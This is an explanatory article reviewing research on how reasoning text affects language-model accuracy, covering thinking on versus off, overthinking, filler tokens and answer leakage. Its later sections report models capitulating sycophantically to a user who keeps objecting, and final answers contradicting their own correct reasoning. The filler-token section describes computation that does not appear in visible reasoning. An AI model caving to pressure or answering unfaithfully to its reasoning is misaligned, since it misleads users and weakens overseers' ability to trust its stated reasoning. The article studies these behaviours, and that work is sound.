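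### The same model with thinking on and off

Researchers can compare the same reasoning model with and without thinking text. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) did this by forcing models to answer immediately. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) asked models to find inconsistencies that peer reviewers had noticed in scientific papers, such as a figure and a sentence that define the same function differently. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) used 100 brainteasers meant to be trivial for people, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street.

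| Task | Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Qwen3 | 25.0% | 58.3% | Caldarella and colleagues |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Qwen3 | 37.0% | 55.8% | Caldarella and colleagues |
| Questions about diagrams (AI2D) | VL-Rethinker | 82.4% | 83.6% | Caldarella and colleagues |
| Inconsistencies in papers | InternVL3.5 38B | 40.4% | 54.4% | Selch and colleagues |
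| Inconsistencies in papers | GLM 4.5V | 43.2% | 51.8% | Selch and colleagues |
| Brainteasers | GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 74.0% | Tang |
| Brainteasers | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 80.3% | Tang |

The 2024 pattern mostly holds, and explaining first still raises accuracy a lot in mathematics. Caldarella and colleagues tested five image models, and none gained more than 1.2 points on the diagram questions. One of them gained 26.6 points on MathVerse, which combines mathematics with diagrams. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarizes a 2025 benchmark that found little or no benefit in 72 domains, many of them involving simple factual questions, and a general benefit in areas such as algorithms, geometry, formal logic and strategic games. When *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) had three models predict how individual people answered a survey, thinking changed accuracy by at most 2 points and made each prediction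 3 to 21 times slower.

The inconsistency task is a clear exception, since most of it isn't calculation. Selch and colleagues looked at questions that InternVL3.5 38B got right only with thinking on. In its thinking text, the model had broken the figure and the passage into small pieces of information that it reused later. These are intermediate results too, though not numbers. It had also restated the answer options in ordinary language. The researchers had put the options into a structured data format to remove hints in the wording, so part of the gain may come from undoing that format.

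Explaining first doesn't always raise accuracy on logic questions either. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares thinking models with ordinary instruction-following ones. The thinking models did better on four of six benchmarks but worse on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions. When a judge found no failure in the reasoning, both kinds of model were right 96% to 99% of the time. The thinking models made fewer errors on some tasks and were better at recovering from them on others. Thinking text can therefore help by giving a model room to correct itself, which a short explanation rarely does.

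Thinking first can change average accuracy only slightly while raising or lowering it sharply on particular kinds of question. Tang found that thinking raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by 33.3 points on questions about social intent and lowered it by 20 on questions that depend on the exact scope of a phrase. GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on questions that tend to prompt a naive physics error. But each category has only five questions, so one question can change a category's score by 20 points.

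Switching thinking off doesn't always remove the explanation. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), a judge model found implicit reasoning in 92% to 100% of the answers that three Qwen3 models wrote with thinking off. Comparing accuracy with thinking on and off may therefore compare a long explanation with a shorter one, and understate how much explaining first adds. Forcing the model to answer immediately avoids this problem, but that format can itself lower accuracy, as it did in the image tests with empty thoughts.

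### Tasks where the explanation leaves out what matters

Explaining first can lower accuracy when what the answer depends on is hard to put into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such tasks among those in psychology where people do worse after thinking aloud. They expected models to do worse too, but only where the difficulty came from the task or from language rather than from a human limit such as a small working memory.

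One task used artificial grammars, hidden rules for stringing letters together. The model saw 15 strings from a grammar and had to decide whether a new string belonged. Half of the new strings did, and the other half had one letter changed. With a prompt to reason first, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4%, and Claude 3 Opus's fell from 70.7% to 62.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy hardly changed. People can often recognize the right strings without being able to state the rule, and the same may be true of models. A model that answers directly can use any regularity it has picked up from the examples. If it explains first, the explanation adds an explicit rule to its input, and that rule may be wrong.

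In the face task, a model saw one face and had to find the same person among five candidates. All the faces in a problem matched on seven features that a description would normally mention, including age group, eye color and hair length, so a verbal description could not separate them. All six models did worse when they reasoned before answering, although the drop for one was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.

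The third task asked models to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds, with feedback. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, and a unique color identified each vehicle. GPT-4o needed 2.9 rounds on average to get every label right when it answered directly, and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it stayed at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by using only the 80% feature. The correct labels from earlier rounds were in its input, but Liu and colleagues think reasoning led the model to rely on the general rule instead.

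Explaining first did not consistently lower accuracy on three other tasks that deliberation makes harder for people. In one, the model judged whether two statements contradicted each other. On one set of statements, reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2%, which is near chance, to 93.9%. It lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the best score without reasoning, from 73.2% to 68.2%. A model has to do fairly well without an explanation before an explanation can do much harm. In another task, models chose the best of four apartments from a long list of features. People forget the features, but a model can reread them all, and three of the four models mostly did better with reasoning. The comparison with people helps predict where explaining first is likely to do harm, but using it requires some judgment about why people fail.

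The kind of explanation a prompt asks for can also lower accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT classify 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It was right 92% of the time with no explanation, 88% when it answered and then scored every word from −1 to 1, and 85% when it scored the words before answering. Word scores can't express how words combine. One sentence said it's "never a good sign" when a film's star spends all of it in a coma, and the model gave "good" 0.8 and "never" −0.5. The scores for the whole sentence add up to 2.3, which points to a positive review, but the model correctly called it negative, contradicting its own explanation.

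Later work has found similar but smaller losses. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a thinking model was 7.7 points worse than its non-thinking counterpart at predicting which wrong option students would choose most often, though 3.4 points better at a more abstract comparison of test questions. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognizing palindromes and hardly affected Gemma4-31B on simple operations with letters. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that thinking lowered the average accuracy of 12 models on judging symmetry, but the confidence interval includes zero, so this loss may be due to chance.

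### Tasks where the explanation adds something false or misleading

A false statement in an explanation can also mislead a model. This can happen in grading, where the model starts with someone else's explanation. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models judge solutions to mathematics problems. On GSM-Plus, a variant of GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B judged 96.0% of solutions correctly when it could write only 10 tokens, but only 85.5% when it could write up to 8,192. Most of the new errors were on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. The model retraced the plausible steps and then accepted the answer.

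So explaining first can lower accuracy even on a mathematical task if the explanation copies an error instead of computing something new. In the same paper, Qwen3-4B improved from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a language task, when it could reason first, whereas Sprague and colleagues had found almost no gain on that dataset. The comparison isn't exact, because Qwen3-4B was acting as a judge.

Models that use tools can also rely on false beliefs in their thinking text instead of evidence they could have obtained. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model acted correctly with thinking off but failed with it on. In one, it worked through a computing problem in its thinking text and confidently reached a wrong answer without ever running the code tool. In another, it wrote a search query to confirm what it already believed instead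 of asking a neutral question. It also concluded, before searching, that it could not access an online document, and gave up.

### Right answers that turn wrong

A model can also reach the right answer in its thinking text and lose it again. Caldarella and colleagues measured how often this happens. They split the thinking text into steps at line breaks and asked for an answer after each step, using a fixed ending that begins "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem". Let zᵢ be 1 if the answer after step i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let N be the last step. A response counts as harmful overthinking if

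zᵢ = 1 for some i < N, and z_N = 0

In 22.1% of its responses on GPQA and 33.3% on AIME 2025, Qwen3 reached the right answer but then ended on a wrong one. If it had stopped at the first right answer every time, it would have scored 77.9% on GPQA instead of 55.8%, and 91.7% on AIME instead of 58.3%. No real system could do this, because it would have to know the right answer already to stop the model there.

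Some of these early right answers must be lucky guesses. GPQA has four options per question, so a model that guessed at random at five separate points would be right at least once 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). Luck is a much weaker explanation on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Caldarella and colleagues make a related argument from their image benchmarks, where right answers turned wrong more often on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%). But if the open-ended questions were also harder and led to longer thinking, the model had more chances to reach the right answer and then abandon it.

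They had another model classify 4,842 of these switches. Errors in logic and misreadings of the image were the main causes, and calculation errors were not the largest group for any model on any benchmark. In one example, the model first counted six bricks correctly, then wrote that two were missing on the right-hand side and changed its answer to five. Its arithmetic and new answer were consistent with that false observation. In another, it first answered correctly that krill would decline if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, even though its explanation correctly said that herring would increase.

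Cutting the thinking text short can lower accuracy. In one experiment, stopping models as soon as the answer had stayed the same for two steps reduced the average length from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2% and the rate of harmful switches rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. Early stopping also removes later steps in which a model would have corrected itself.

Long reasoning seems especially likely to lead to errors on questions about what other people know or believe. According to *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), correct answers to these questions tend to follow short thinking text, while errors tend to follow long text in which later reasoning often replaces a correct first answer. The paper's explanation is that evidence builds up in mathematics because each step can be checked, but a guess about someone's perspective may shift without any such check.

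It is hard to tell whether longer thinking causes wrong answers, because hard questions lead to both. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found that explicit changes of strategy, such as "let me try another way", were more than four times as common in wrong responses as in right ones. Wrong responses also had more unproductive self-reflection than right ones of similar length. Length alone therefore can't explain the difference, but difficulty still could, since a model may try another way because it is stuck on a hard question.

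*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often follows an inverted U, rising as the reasoning gets longer and then falling. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) discusses two possible causes. One is that errors accumulate. Breaking a problem into more steps makes each step easier, but it also adds chances to go wrong. If every step had a 1% chance of an error that the model never fixed, only about 37% of 100-step solutions would be free of errors. The paper favors the other cause, a limit on attention, which is the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens.

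Standard tests may miss the decline. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that models stayed accurate on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks as their reasoning grew longer. Finding conditions under which accuracy fell required new tasks. The results show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Correct solutions that models discard

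Sometimes the correct solution is already in the thinking text and the model doesn't accept it. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, gave three models problems from the 2024 AIME competition. At each point where a model wrote "Wait" or "Alternatively" in its thinking text, they inserted the full correct solution, with its reasoning and answer, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue from there.

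After receiving the solution, the models often wrote thousands more tokens, doubted it and sometimes ended with a wrong answer. On one problem, a model accepted the right answer, 315, almost 3,000 tokens after receiving it, and gave its limited time as a reason for accepting it. In a rare positive case, the model began to accept the solution reliably only after its seventeenth thought, perhaps because it had by then worked out enough to follow it.

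Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues conclude that these models are poor at recognizing valid solutions. Their experiment better supports a narrower conclusion, that the models can reject a valid solution when nothing in the input marks it as correct. The inserted text usually began with "Alternatively", a word these models use to introduce another attempt, and many of their attempts fail. The model therefore had to check the solution like any other candidate, and a model that couldn't solve the problem may not be able to check a solution either. The paper also gives no overall rate at which the models rejected the solution, and two of the three models were small, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

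## What in the explanation does the helping

Explaining first raises accuracy most on mathematics and other step-by-step tasks, but that pattern doesn't show how the explanation helps. The explanation may already state the answer, so the model only has to copy it. It may contain useful partial work, such as an equation or a subtotal. The model may have been able to answer without the explanation, in which case it didn't help. Or extra text may help regardless of its content, because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token and so does more computation before it answers.

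Four measurements on the same questions would separate these sources. Let A₀ be a model's accuracy with no explanation, A_f its accuracy with meaningless filler of the same length, A_w its accuracy with an explanation that omits the answer, and A_e its accuracy with the complete explanation. Then

A_e = A₀ + (A_f − A₀) + (A_w − A_f) + (A_e − A_w)

A model's performance with an explanation has four parts: what the model could do without one, and the benefits of extra computation, of partial work, and of having the answer in the text. Most experiments measure only one or two of these.

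### Thinking text cut into ten pieces

When a model reads its own explanation, it has the same knowledge as when it wrote it, which makes the sources of the help hard to separate. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore had one model write the thinking text and another read it. They paired each of three stronger writers with each of four weaker readers, for twelve pairs in total. All seven models are small, with at most 20 billion parameters.

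The researchers split each text at sentence boundaries into ten pieces of roughly equal length. A reader got no text, then the first piece, then the first two, and so on up to the whole text. At each point it answered under two conditions:

- Forced answer: software closed the thinking text and added "Based on the reasoning so far, the final answer is". The reader had to answer from what the text already contained.
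- Continued reasoning: software left the thinking text open, and the reader could write more of it before answering.

Readers given the whole text did almost as well as the writers. The average gap was 0.17 points on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles about matching people and belongings to houses. On their own, the readers solved 16% to 46% of the AIME problems, and the writers solved 70% to 84%.

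To measure answer leakage, Cheng and colleagues found the first piece in which the text states the correct final answer. For AIME, they used a program to search for the correct number standing on its own. For the other two sets, they used a DeepSeek model as the judge and agreed with it in all 100 cases they checked. They then compared where the answer first appeared with where each reader first answered correctly.

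| Questions | Forced answers first correct before the text states the answer | The same, with continued reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5% | 88.1% |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1% | 77.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | not given |

On AIME, 94.5% of first correct forced answers came at or after the point where the answer appeared. The readers' scores also rose almost together, even though one reader can solve three times as many of these problems as another when working alone. Both results suggest that the readers copy the answer. The 94.5% may be slightly too high, because the program also counts chance appearances of the right number in earlier steps. A writer also tends to state its answer right after the last step of the solution, so the same piece often contains both the last step and the answer.

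The 88.1% for continued reasoning has a different weakness, which is that it includes successes on problems the reader could solve with no text. The researchers therefore counted the cases in which a reader failed with no text and then succeeded with part of the text that did not yet contain the answer. They found 494 such cases among the 1,080 combinations of 12 pairs and 90 problems, or about 46%. Some of these are due to luck, since a reader that solves a problem only some of the time may fail at first and succeed on a later try.

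A judge model sorted the 494 by the kind of help the text gave. In 235, the text mainly set up an approach. For example, for a game in which players remove one or four tokens, it defined a losing position and gave a way to find the others. In 234, it already contained a derived result, such as the equation 100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000. The other 25 were mixed or unclear. The labels are rough, since the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked. Sprague and colleagues had found that a plan alone gave only a small part of the benefit on many datasets. Plans probably helped more here because these readers had room to carry them out.

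Copying and partial work are therefore compatible explanations on AIME. In ordinary use, one model writes the whole text, and the answer appears in it because the model did the partial work first. The forced answers show how a reader gets the answer from a finished text, and continued reasoning shows how much an unfinished text helps.

ZebraLogic is similar once its answer is broken into parts. The answer is a grid, and it counts as correct only if every cell is right. The 40.1% in the table understates the importance of copying, because a text can fill in most of the grid before it states the complete solution. When readers first gave a correct forced answer, the text had already stated 82.8% of the cells on average. With continued reasoning, the average was 37.7%.

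The result is different on MMLU-Pro, whose questions test knowledge and have up to ten options. The readers' scores differed before the readers had seen any text, and mostly stayed in the same order until near the end. In many of the 64.4% of cases, a reader probably knew the answer or could narrow down the options. The count also includes some lucky guesses, because it takes a reader's first correct answer even if the reader later changes it.

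### Explanations with the answer removed

Forced answering shows when a reader succeeds, but it doesn't remove the answer from a finished text. To remove it, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, used OpenAI's o4-mini to delete every sentence that stated a final answer, result or conclusion, and left the rest word for word. They then put the edited text between the thinking tags of five models.

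The main test used 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, which ask for a clinical value based on a patient's notes. Two models gave the same answer 25% of the time at baseline and up to 66% when they read the same explanation. Some of the increase came from models giving the same wrong answer. A calculation has many possible wrong results, so two models seldom reach the same one by chance. The shared explanation must have led them to it, even without stating a final answer.

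The table shows each reader's accuracy, in percent, when given text from each writer. Nvidia's Nemotron has 1.5 billion parameters, OpenThinker has 7 billion, GPT-OSS has 20 billion, and QwQ and DAPO have 32 billion each.

| Thinking text | Nemotron | OpenThinker | GPT-OSS | QwQ | DAPO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 | 29 |
| The reader's own | 14 | 24 | 43 | 38 | 41 | 32 |
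| From Nemotron | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 | 23 |
| From OpenThinker | 21 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 | 24 |
| From GPT-OSS | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 | 39 |
| From QwQ | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 | 37 |
| From DAPO | 31 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 41 | 38 |

Each figure rests on 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the large ones are clear enough. GPT-OSS answered 45% of the questions correctly with empty thinking and 24% with Nemotron's text. A poor explanation can therefore almost halve the number of questions a good model answers correctly. This is the opposite of bypass, because GPT-OSS still had the question and could have done much better by ignoring the explanation.

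It also seems to conflict with the experiment by Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues, in which models doubted correct solutions inserted into their thinking text. The format may explain the difference. The thinking text was already closed here, whereas in their experiment it was still open and the model could keep checking. Models may have learned in training to treat closed thinking text as finished work.

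Weak models did better when given good explanations from other models. OpenThinker's score rose from 18% to 44% with GPT-OSS's explanations, about the same as GPT-OSS's own score. The stronger models gained almost nothing from their own explanations, perhaps because a model whose thinking section is left empty can still work through the calculation in its visible reply.

Pal and colleagues also ran the test with the answers left in, which estimates the last term in the formula above. Nemotron was right 10% of the time with no text, 26% with GPT-OSS's text minus the stated answers, and 39% with the complete text. So 13 points of its 29-point gain came from the stated answer, and the other 16 from partial work and extra computation together. That division is approximate, because deleting the sentence that states the result may leave the last line of arithmetic in place. For OpenThinker, leaving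 the answers in made no consistent difference.

When a model's answers are usually wrong, stating them in its explanations makes other models that read those explanations less accurate. Deleting the stated answers from Nemotron's text raised QwQ's accuracy from 22% to 30% and DAPO's from 29% to 34%.

An explanation can also become more persuasive without becoming more useful. After reinforcement learning on MedCalc-Bench, a small DeepSeek model's explanations led pairs of other models to the same answer 39% of the time, up from 11%, but the accuracy of those other models when given the explanations stayed at about 30%.

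### Questions the reader could have answered anyway

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave an earlier model with 175 billion parameters only part of its own explanation and had it answer. The explanation changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Explaining first raised accuracy by 0.8 to 2.7 points on the science sets and by 15.3 points on AQuA. Without explaining, the model already answered between 82% and 96% of the questions in each science set correctly.

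An explanation can change an answer for the worse. Answers on LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service exam, depended on the explanation more than those on any other dataset tested except AQuA, yet accuracy rose by just one point. The explanations must have corrected only slightly more answers than they made wrong.

A larger transfer experiment had a similar result for commonsense questions. In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) paired four writers with seven readers and gave the readers the writers' explanations unchanged. The readers reached the writer's answer on 96.6% of GSM8K questions and 80.5% of CommonsenseQA questions. Nearly half of that difference comes from one reader, Mistral 7B, which matched the writers on only 33% of CommonsenseQA questions, while the other six averaged about 88%.

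The readers differed more in how well they answered without an explanation. On questions that all four writers had answered correctly, Gemma2 2B got 457 of 602 right on CommonsenseQA but only 40 of 833 on GSM8K. Explanations could therefore correct at most a quarter of its CommonsenseQA answers, but nearly all of its GSM8K answers.

Aggarwal and colleagues report that explanations corrected 64% to 74% of the errors readers made on their own, depending on the question set, and that this rate depended more on the reader than on the writer. Two results weaken that evidence. Gemma3 12B answered only 50 of 757 four-option science questions correctly on its own, far below chance, so many of its errors were probably answers in the wrong format. Falcon3 10B matched the writers' answers on 97% of GSM8K questions in one test, yet their explanations corrected only 49% of its GSM8K errors in another.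 If it had read the same text in both tests, the correction rate would have been above 90%. Perhaps the second test left out the final answers, in which case the gap would measure copying, but the paper does not describe removing them.

### Extra tokens without an explanation

A model passes every token through the same stack of layers, and at each layer a token can take in information from earlier tokens. Extra tokens therefore give the model more places to hold and process information, even if they mean nothing to a reader.

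Early experiments found no benefit from replacing the explanation with dots. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models write a row of dots before answering, one for each character of the equation the problem required. The models did about as well as with no explanation. They also did no better when they wrote the explanation after the answer. Lanham and colleagues replaced explanations with dots, up to the length of the longest explanation for each question. Accuracy didn't rise, and it fell slightly on some tasks.

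However, a model can learn to use meaningless tokens. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) added a pause token to the training text of a model with one billion parameters. The model improved on eight of nine tasks when both its initial training and its fine-tuning included pauses. It gained 18 points on SQuAD, a reading comprehension set, and 8 on CommonsenseQA, but only one on GSM8K, from 7.5% to 8.5%. When only fine-tuning included pauses, the gains were smaller and less common, and the GSM8K score fell.

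Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, explain which problems filler can help with. One of their tasks gives a model a list of number tuples and asks whether any three add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit:

xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 (mod 10)

A small model failed to determine whether any three tuples added up to a required sum when it had to answer at once, but it reached 100% accuracy when it could output dots first. In principle, the model can use each dot to add up one pair of tuples and, at the next layer, search for a third that completes the sum. It can process all the pairs in parallel, then check at the answer position whether any search succeeded. On a second task, dots brought accuracy to 94%. The model learned to use the dots only when its training included written solutions that also broke the problem into independent parts. Solutions in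 which later steps depended on earlier results did not teach it to do so.

Filler tokens, such as dots, let a model do more operations in parallel but not more in sequence. In a model with L layers, a chain of operations that each depend on the one before can have only about L steps before the answer, however many dots come first, because the output at a dot is never fed back in at the bottom layer. Each token the model writes is fed back in, so after s written tokens the chain can be about (s + 1) · L steps long. A long sequential calculation therefore needs written intermediate results, even in a model that uses filler well.

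Recent large models benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between the question and the answer. In one task, the model gets equations such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 and has to find 3da − 79, which is 164.

| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
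| Chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% |
| A recalled fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| The sum of two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| The sum of two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |

Filler before the question did not help, and not every large model benefited from filler. A Qwen3 model with 480 billion parameters improved slightly on a letter task but not on addition.

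At least some of the gain comes from the model working on the question itself. Brauer and colleagues took DeepSeek V3's stored internal state at the dots for one question and inserted it while the model answered another. On the task that required recalling one fact, the model then gave the first question's answer 13% of the time.

Other gains from filler have a different cause. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 points, depending on the task, model and kind of filler. On four-digit multiplication without worked examples, one model still benefited when the researchers prevented the filler from drawing on any earlier text, so that gain could not have come from computation on the question at the filler tokens. Filler can also change how a model responds. Lists of animals or colors cut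 another model's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to nearly zero because it stopped giving short answers. The difference A_f − A₀ therefore includes effects of the prompt as well as extra computation. The paper also reports that filler helps less than an ordinary explanation.

When a model writes out its steps, the values in them seem to matter more than the wording around them. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* studied multi-step arithmetic and found that each value becomes readable in the model's internal state a few tokens before the model writes it. Brauer and colleagues saw the same in DeepSeek V3 when it wrote out its steps. When it produced dots instead, the values appeared in the order the model computes them when it answers immediately, but spread over more positions. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) compares written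 results to the values a program stores in variables. It also reports that a single internal vector can hold several digits of a number without loss of accuracy, up to a limit.

### Which source dominates on which task

In competition mathematics, the partial work in an explanation helps most. A reader that must answer immediately copies the result, but one that can keep working often needs only a plan or a few derived equations. The same is true of logic puzzles, where the partial work consists largely of pieces of the answer. In medical calculations, partial work helps readers that are weaker than the writer, and stating the answer adds much only for the weakest reader.

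On exam questions about facts, school science and common sense, most of the accuracy comes from what the reader already knows. This fits the small gains Sprague and colleagues found on commonsense questions. A correct answer after a good explanation is therefore weak evidence that the explanation helped.

Extra computation helps most on short chains of arithmetic, at least in some recent models. DeepSeek V3's 30-point gain is large, but the model could already solve nearly a third of those problems without writing anything. Longer problems need more dependent steps than the model's layers can perform, so dots can't replace written intermediate results.

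## How an answer comes to contradict its explanation

Models usually give the answer that their explanation supports, and the exceptions have more than one cause. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) suggests that they may occur because training mainly rewards the final result, not an accurate summary of the reasoning, and because recent text often has too much influence on the final output. The influence of recent text can't explain the first case below, in which the last result the model wrote was right but its answer was the opposite.

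### The right result, then the opposite answer

Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, tested whether models can apply a logical rule when it has an unfamiliar name. Their Novel Operator Test uses nine Boolean operators, which combine two true-or-false values into one. AND, OR, XOR and IF-THEN keep their usual names, while four less common operators have the invented names BLIF, TARN, QUEX and DREM. The ninth, ZENT, is XOR under an invented name, so any difference between results for ZENT and XOR must come from the name or from chance.

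Each problem lists the operator's output for every pair of inputs, and the model must find the value of a chain such as ((A ZENT B) ZENT C) ZENT D. Depth is the number of operations, so this chain has depth 3. The researchers generated 50 problems for each operator at each depth.

At depth 7, Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong. In all 31, it worked through the seven steps correctly, reached "True" at the last one, and then answered "False". It made 34 more errors on a second sample of 300 problems, and a program confirmed the same contradiction in every one. When the chains mixed different operators, 17 of its 19 errors were contradictions.

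The table shows the number of errors out of 50 for the six operators in both samples.

| Operator | True when | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | exactly one input is true | 0 | 0 |
| ZENT | exactly one input is true | 10 | 9 |
| IF-THEN | the first is false or the second is true | 8 | 15 |
| DREM | both inputs are the same | 8 | 4 |
| TARN | both inputs are false | 5 | 6 |
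| BLIF | the first is true and the second is false | 0 | 0 |

One possible cause is that familiar patterns interfere with unfamiliar rules. XOR and ZENT are the same rule, but Claude made errors only under the invented name, ZENT, which supports this explanation. Rao and colleagues conclude that the name alone doesn't matter, but they base this on depth 5, where the two scores were close. Claude also made many errors on IF-THEN, a familiar operator, which counts against interference.

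The paper's direct evidence of interference comes from shorter chains, and it is weaker than it seems. At depth 2, all 14 of Claude's wrong answers for DREM were the answers that AND would have given. With three variables, a DREM chain is true when an odd number of them are true, and an AND chain is true only when all three are. The two chains therefore give different answers only when DREM is true and AND is false. This means all 14 errors were "False" when the correct answer was "True", as at depth 7, so a general tendency to answer "False" could also have produced them.

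A tendency toward "False" fits the depth-7 errors better, but it can't be the whole explanation. Claude made no errors on OR or QUEX, even though their depth-7 chains are true for 255 of the 256 possible inputs. Chains of AND and BLIF are false for 255 of 256 inputs, so this tendency would rarely cause errors on them. BLIF's perfect score therefore means little, even though the paper treats BLIF as a control. XOR is a better control because half of its chains are true.

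Rao and colleagues suggest that uncertainty builds up over a long chain and Claude then defaults to answering "False". However, Claude made no errors at depth 8 on any operator with an invented name. They speculate that it becomes more careful with longer chains but did not test this. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini scored at least 98% on every group of operators from depth 6 to depth 10, which shows that long chains don't cause the problem in every model.

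The evidence that the failure comes after the reasoning is stronger. The researchers put each of the first 31 explanations into a new conversation and asked what value the last step had produced. Claude gave the right value all 31 times and GPT-4o 30 times. The researchers also prompted Claude to look up each step in the truth table and write down the result, which reduced the errors in the second sample from 34 to none. That prompt also placed the final answer directly after the last result, so it may have helped Claude carry the result over to its answer as well as reason correctly.

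The errors were partly random. The researchers repeated the test at three settings of temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Claude contradicted itself in about 6% of responses at all three settings, but not always on the same problems. At temperature zero, where randomness should be minimal, only 46% of the original 31 errors recurred.

### A user who keeps objecting

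In the dialogues that Li and colleagues studied, a simulated user objects to the model's answer eight times without giving new evidence, and repeats the question each time. Some objections express doubt, such as "Are you sure?", and others appeal to emotion, popular opinion or expertise. One is an insult, and two name a wrong answer.

The researchers found the first reply in which the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. A judge model then extracted the conclusion from that reply's thinking text. If that conclusion was still right even though the answer was wrong, the researchers called the reply an unfaithful capitulation.

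In one example, Qwen3-32B was asked where in the body tonsillar tissue is commonly found. It first chose option C, a place between two folds of tissue. After one "Are you sure?", it went through the options again in its thinking text and concluded that C was right. But in its reply it chose option D, all three of the listed sites.

Li and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with and without thinking. The last column below is the product of the two before it, and estimates how often a right answer turned wrong while the reasoning stayed right.

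| Questions | Thinking | Right answer turned wrong | Reasoning still right in those cases | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 12.0% | 50.7% | 6.1% |
| General knowledge | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 17.5% | 50.0% | 8.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% | 5.4% |

Li and colleagues take the difference between 50.7% and 12.8% as evidence that a separate reasoning channel causes these contradictions. The last column shows a much smaller increase, from 3.9% to 6.1%. The rate at which the reasoning and the answer both went wrong changed more, falling from about 26% to about 6% on the general knowledge questions. Thinking therefore made the model much better at resisting the user, but it protected the reasoning more than the answer, so contradictions made up a larger share of the remaining failures. With thinking off, there may also be little reasoning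 for the answer to contradict.

In a related test, all five sizes of Qwen3 had a higher share of failures with correct reasoning when thinking was on. The evidence from other model families is thin. On MMLU-Pro, the reasoning was correct in 52.9% of 17 failures for GPT-OSS-20B, which has a separate reasoning channel, and in 22.2% of 9 failures for Gemma-4-31B, which the researchers set up to reason in its visible reply. On GSM8K, it was correct in 32% of 25 failures for Qwen3-32B. The answer to an arithmetic problem is normally the last number in the calculation, which leaves less room for a different answer.

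To find where the change happens, the researchers looked at the probability Qwen3-32B assigned to each answer letter right after its thinking text. In 84% of the 80 contradictory replies they examined, the right letter was the most probable, and its average probability was 0.82. In the 197 replies they examined where the thinking text was wrong but the final answer was right, the right letter was the most probable only 1.5% of the time. In both groups, an immediate answer would usually have agreed with the thinking text.

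Li and colleagues believe that attention to the user's wrong option overrides the right answer. In support, they report that the contradictions are concentrated where the user names a wrong option, but they did not measure attention. Their explanation also can't account for the tonsil example, where the user had named no option. A later section covers another possibility, that the model does new reasoning in the answer stage.

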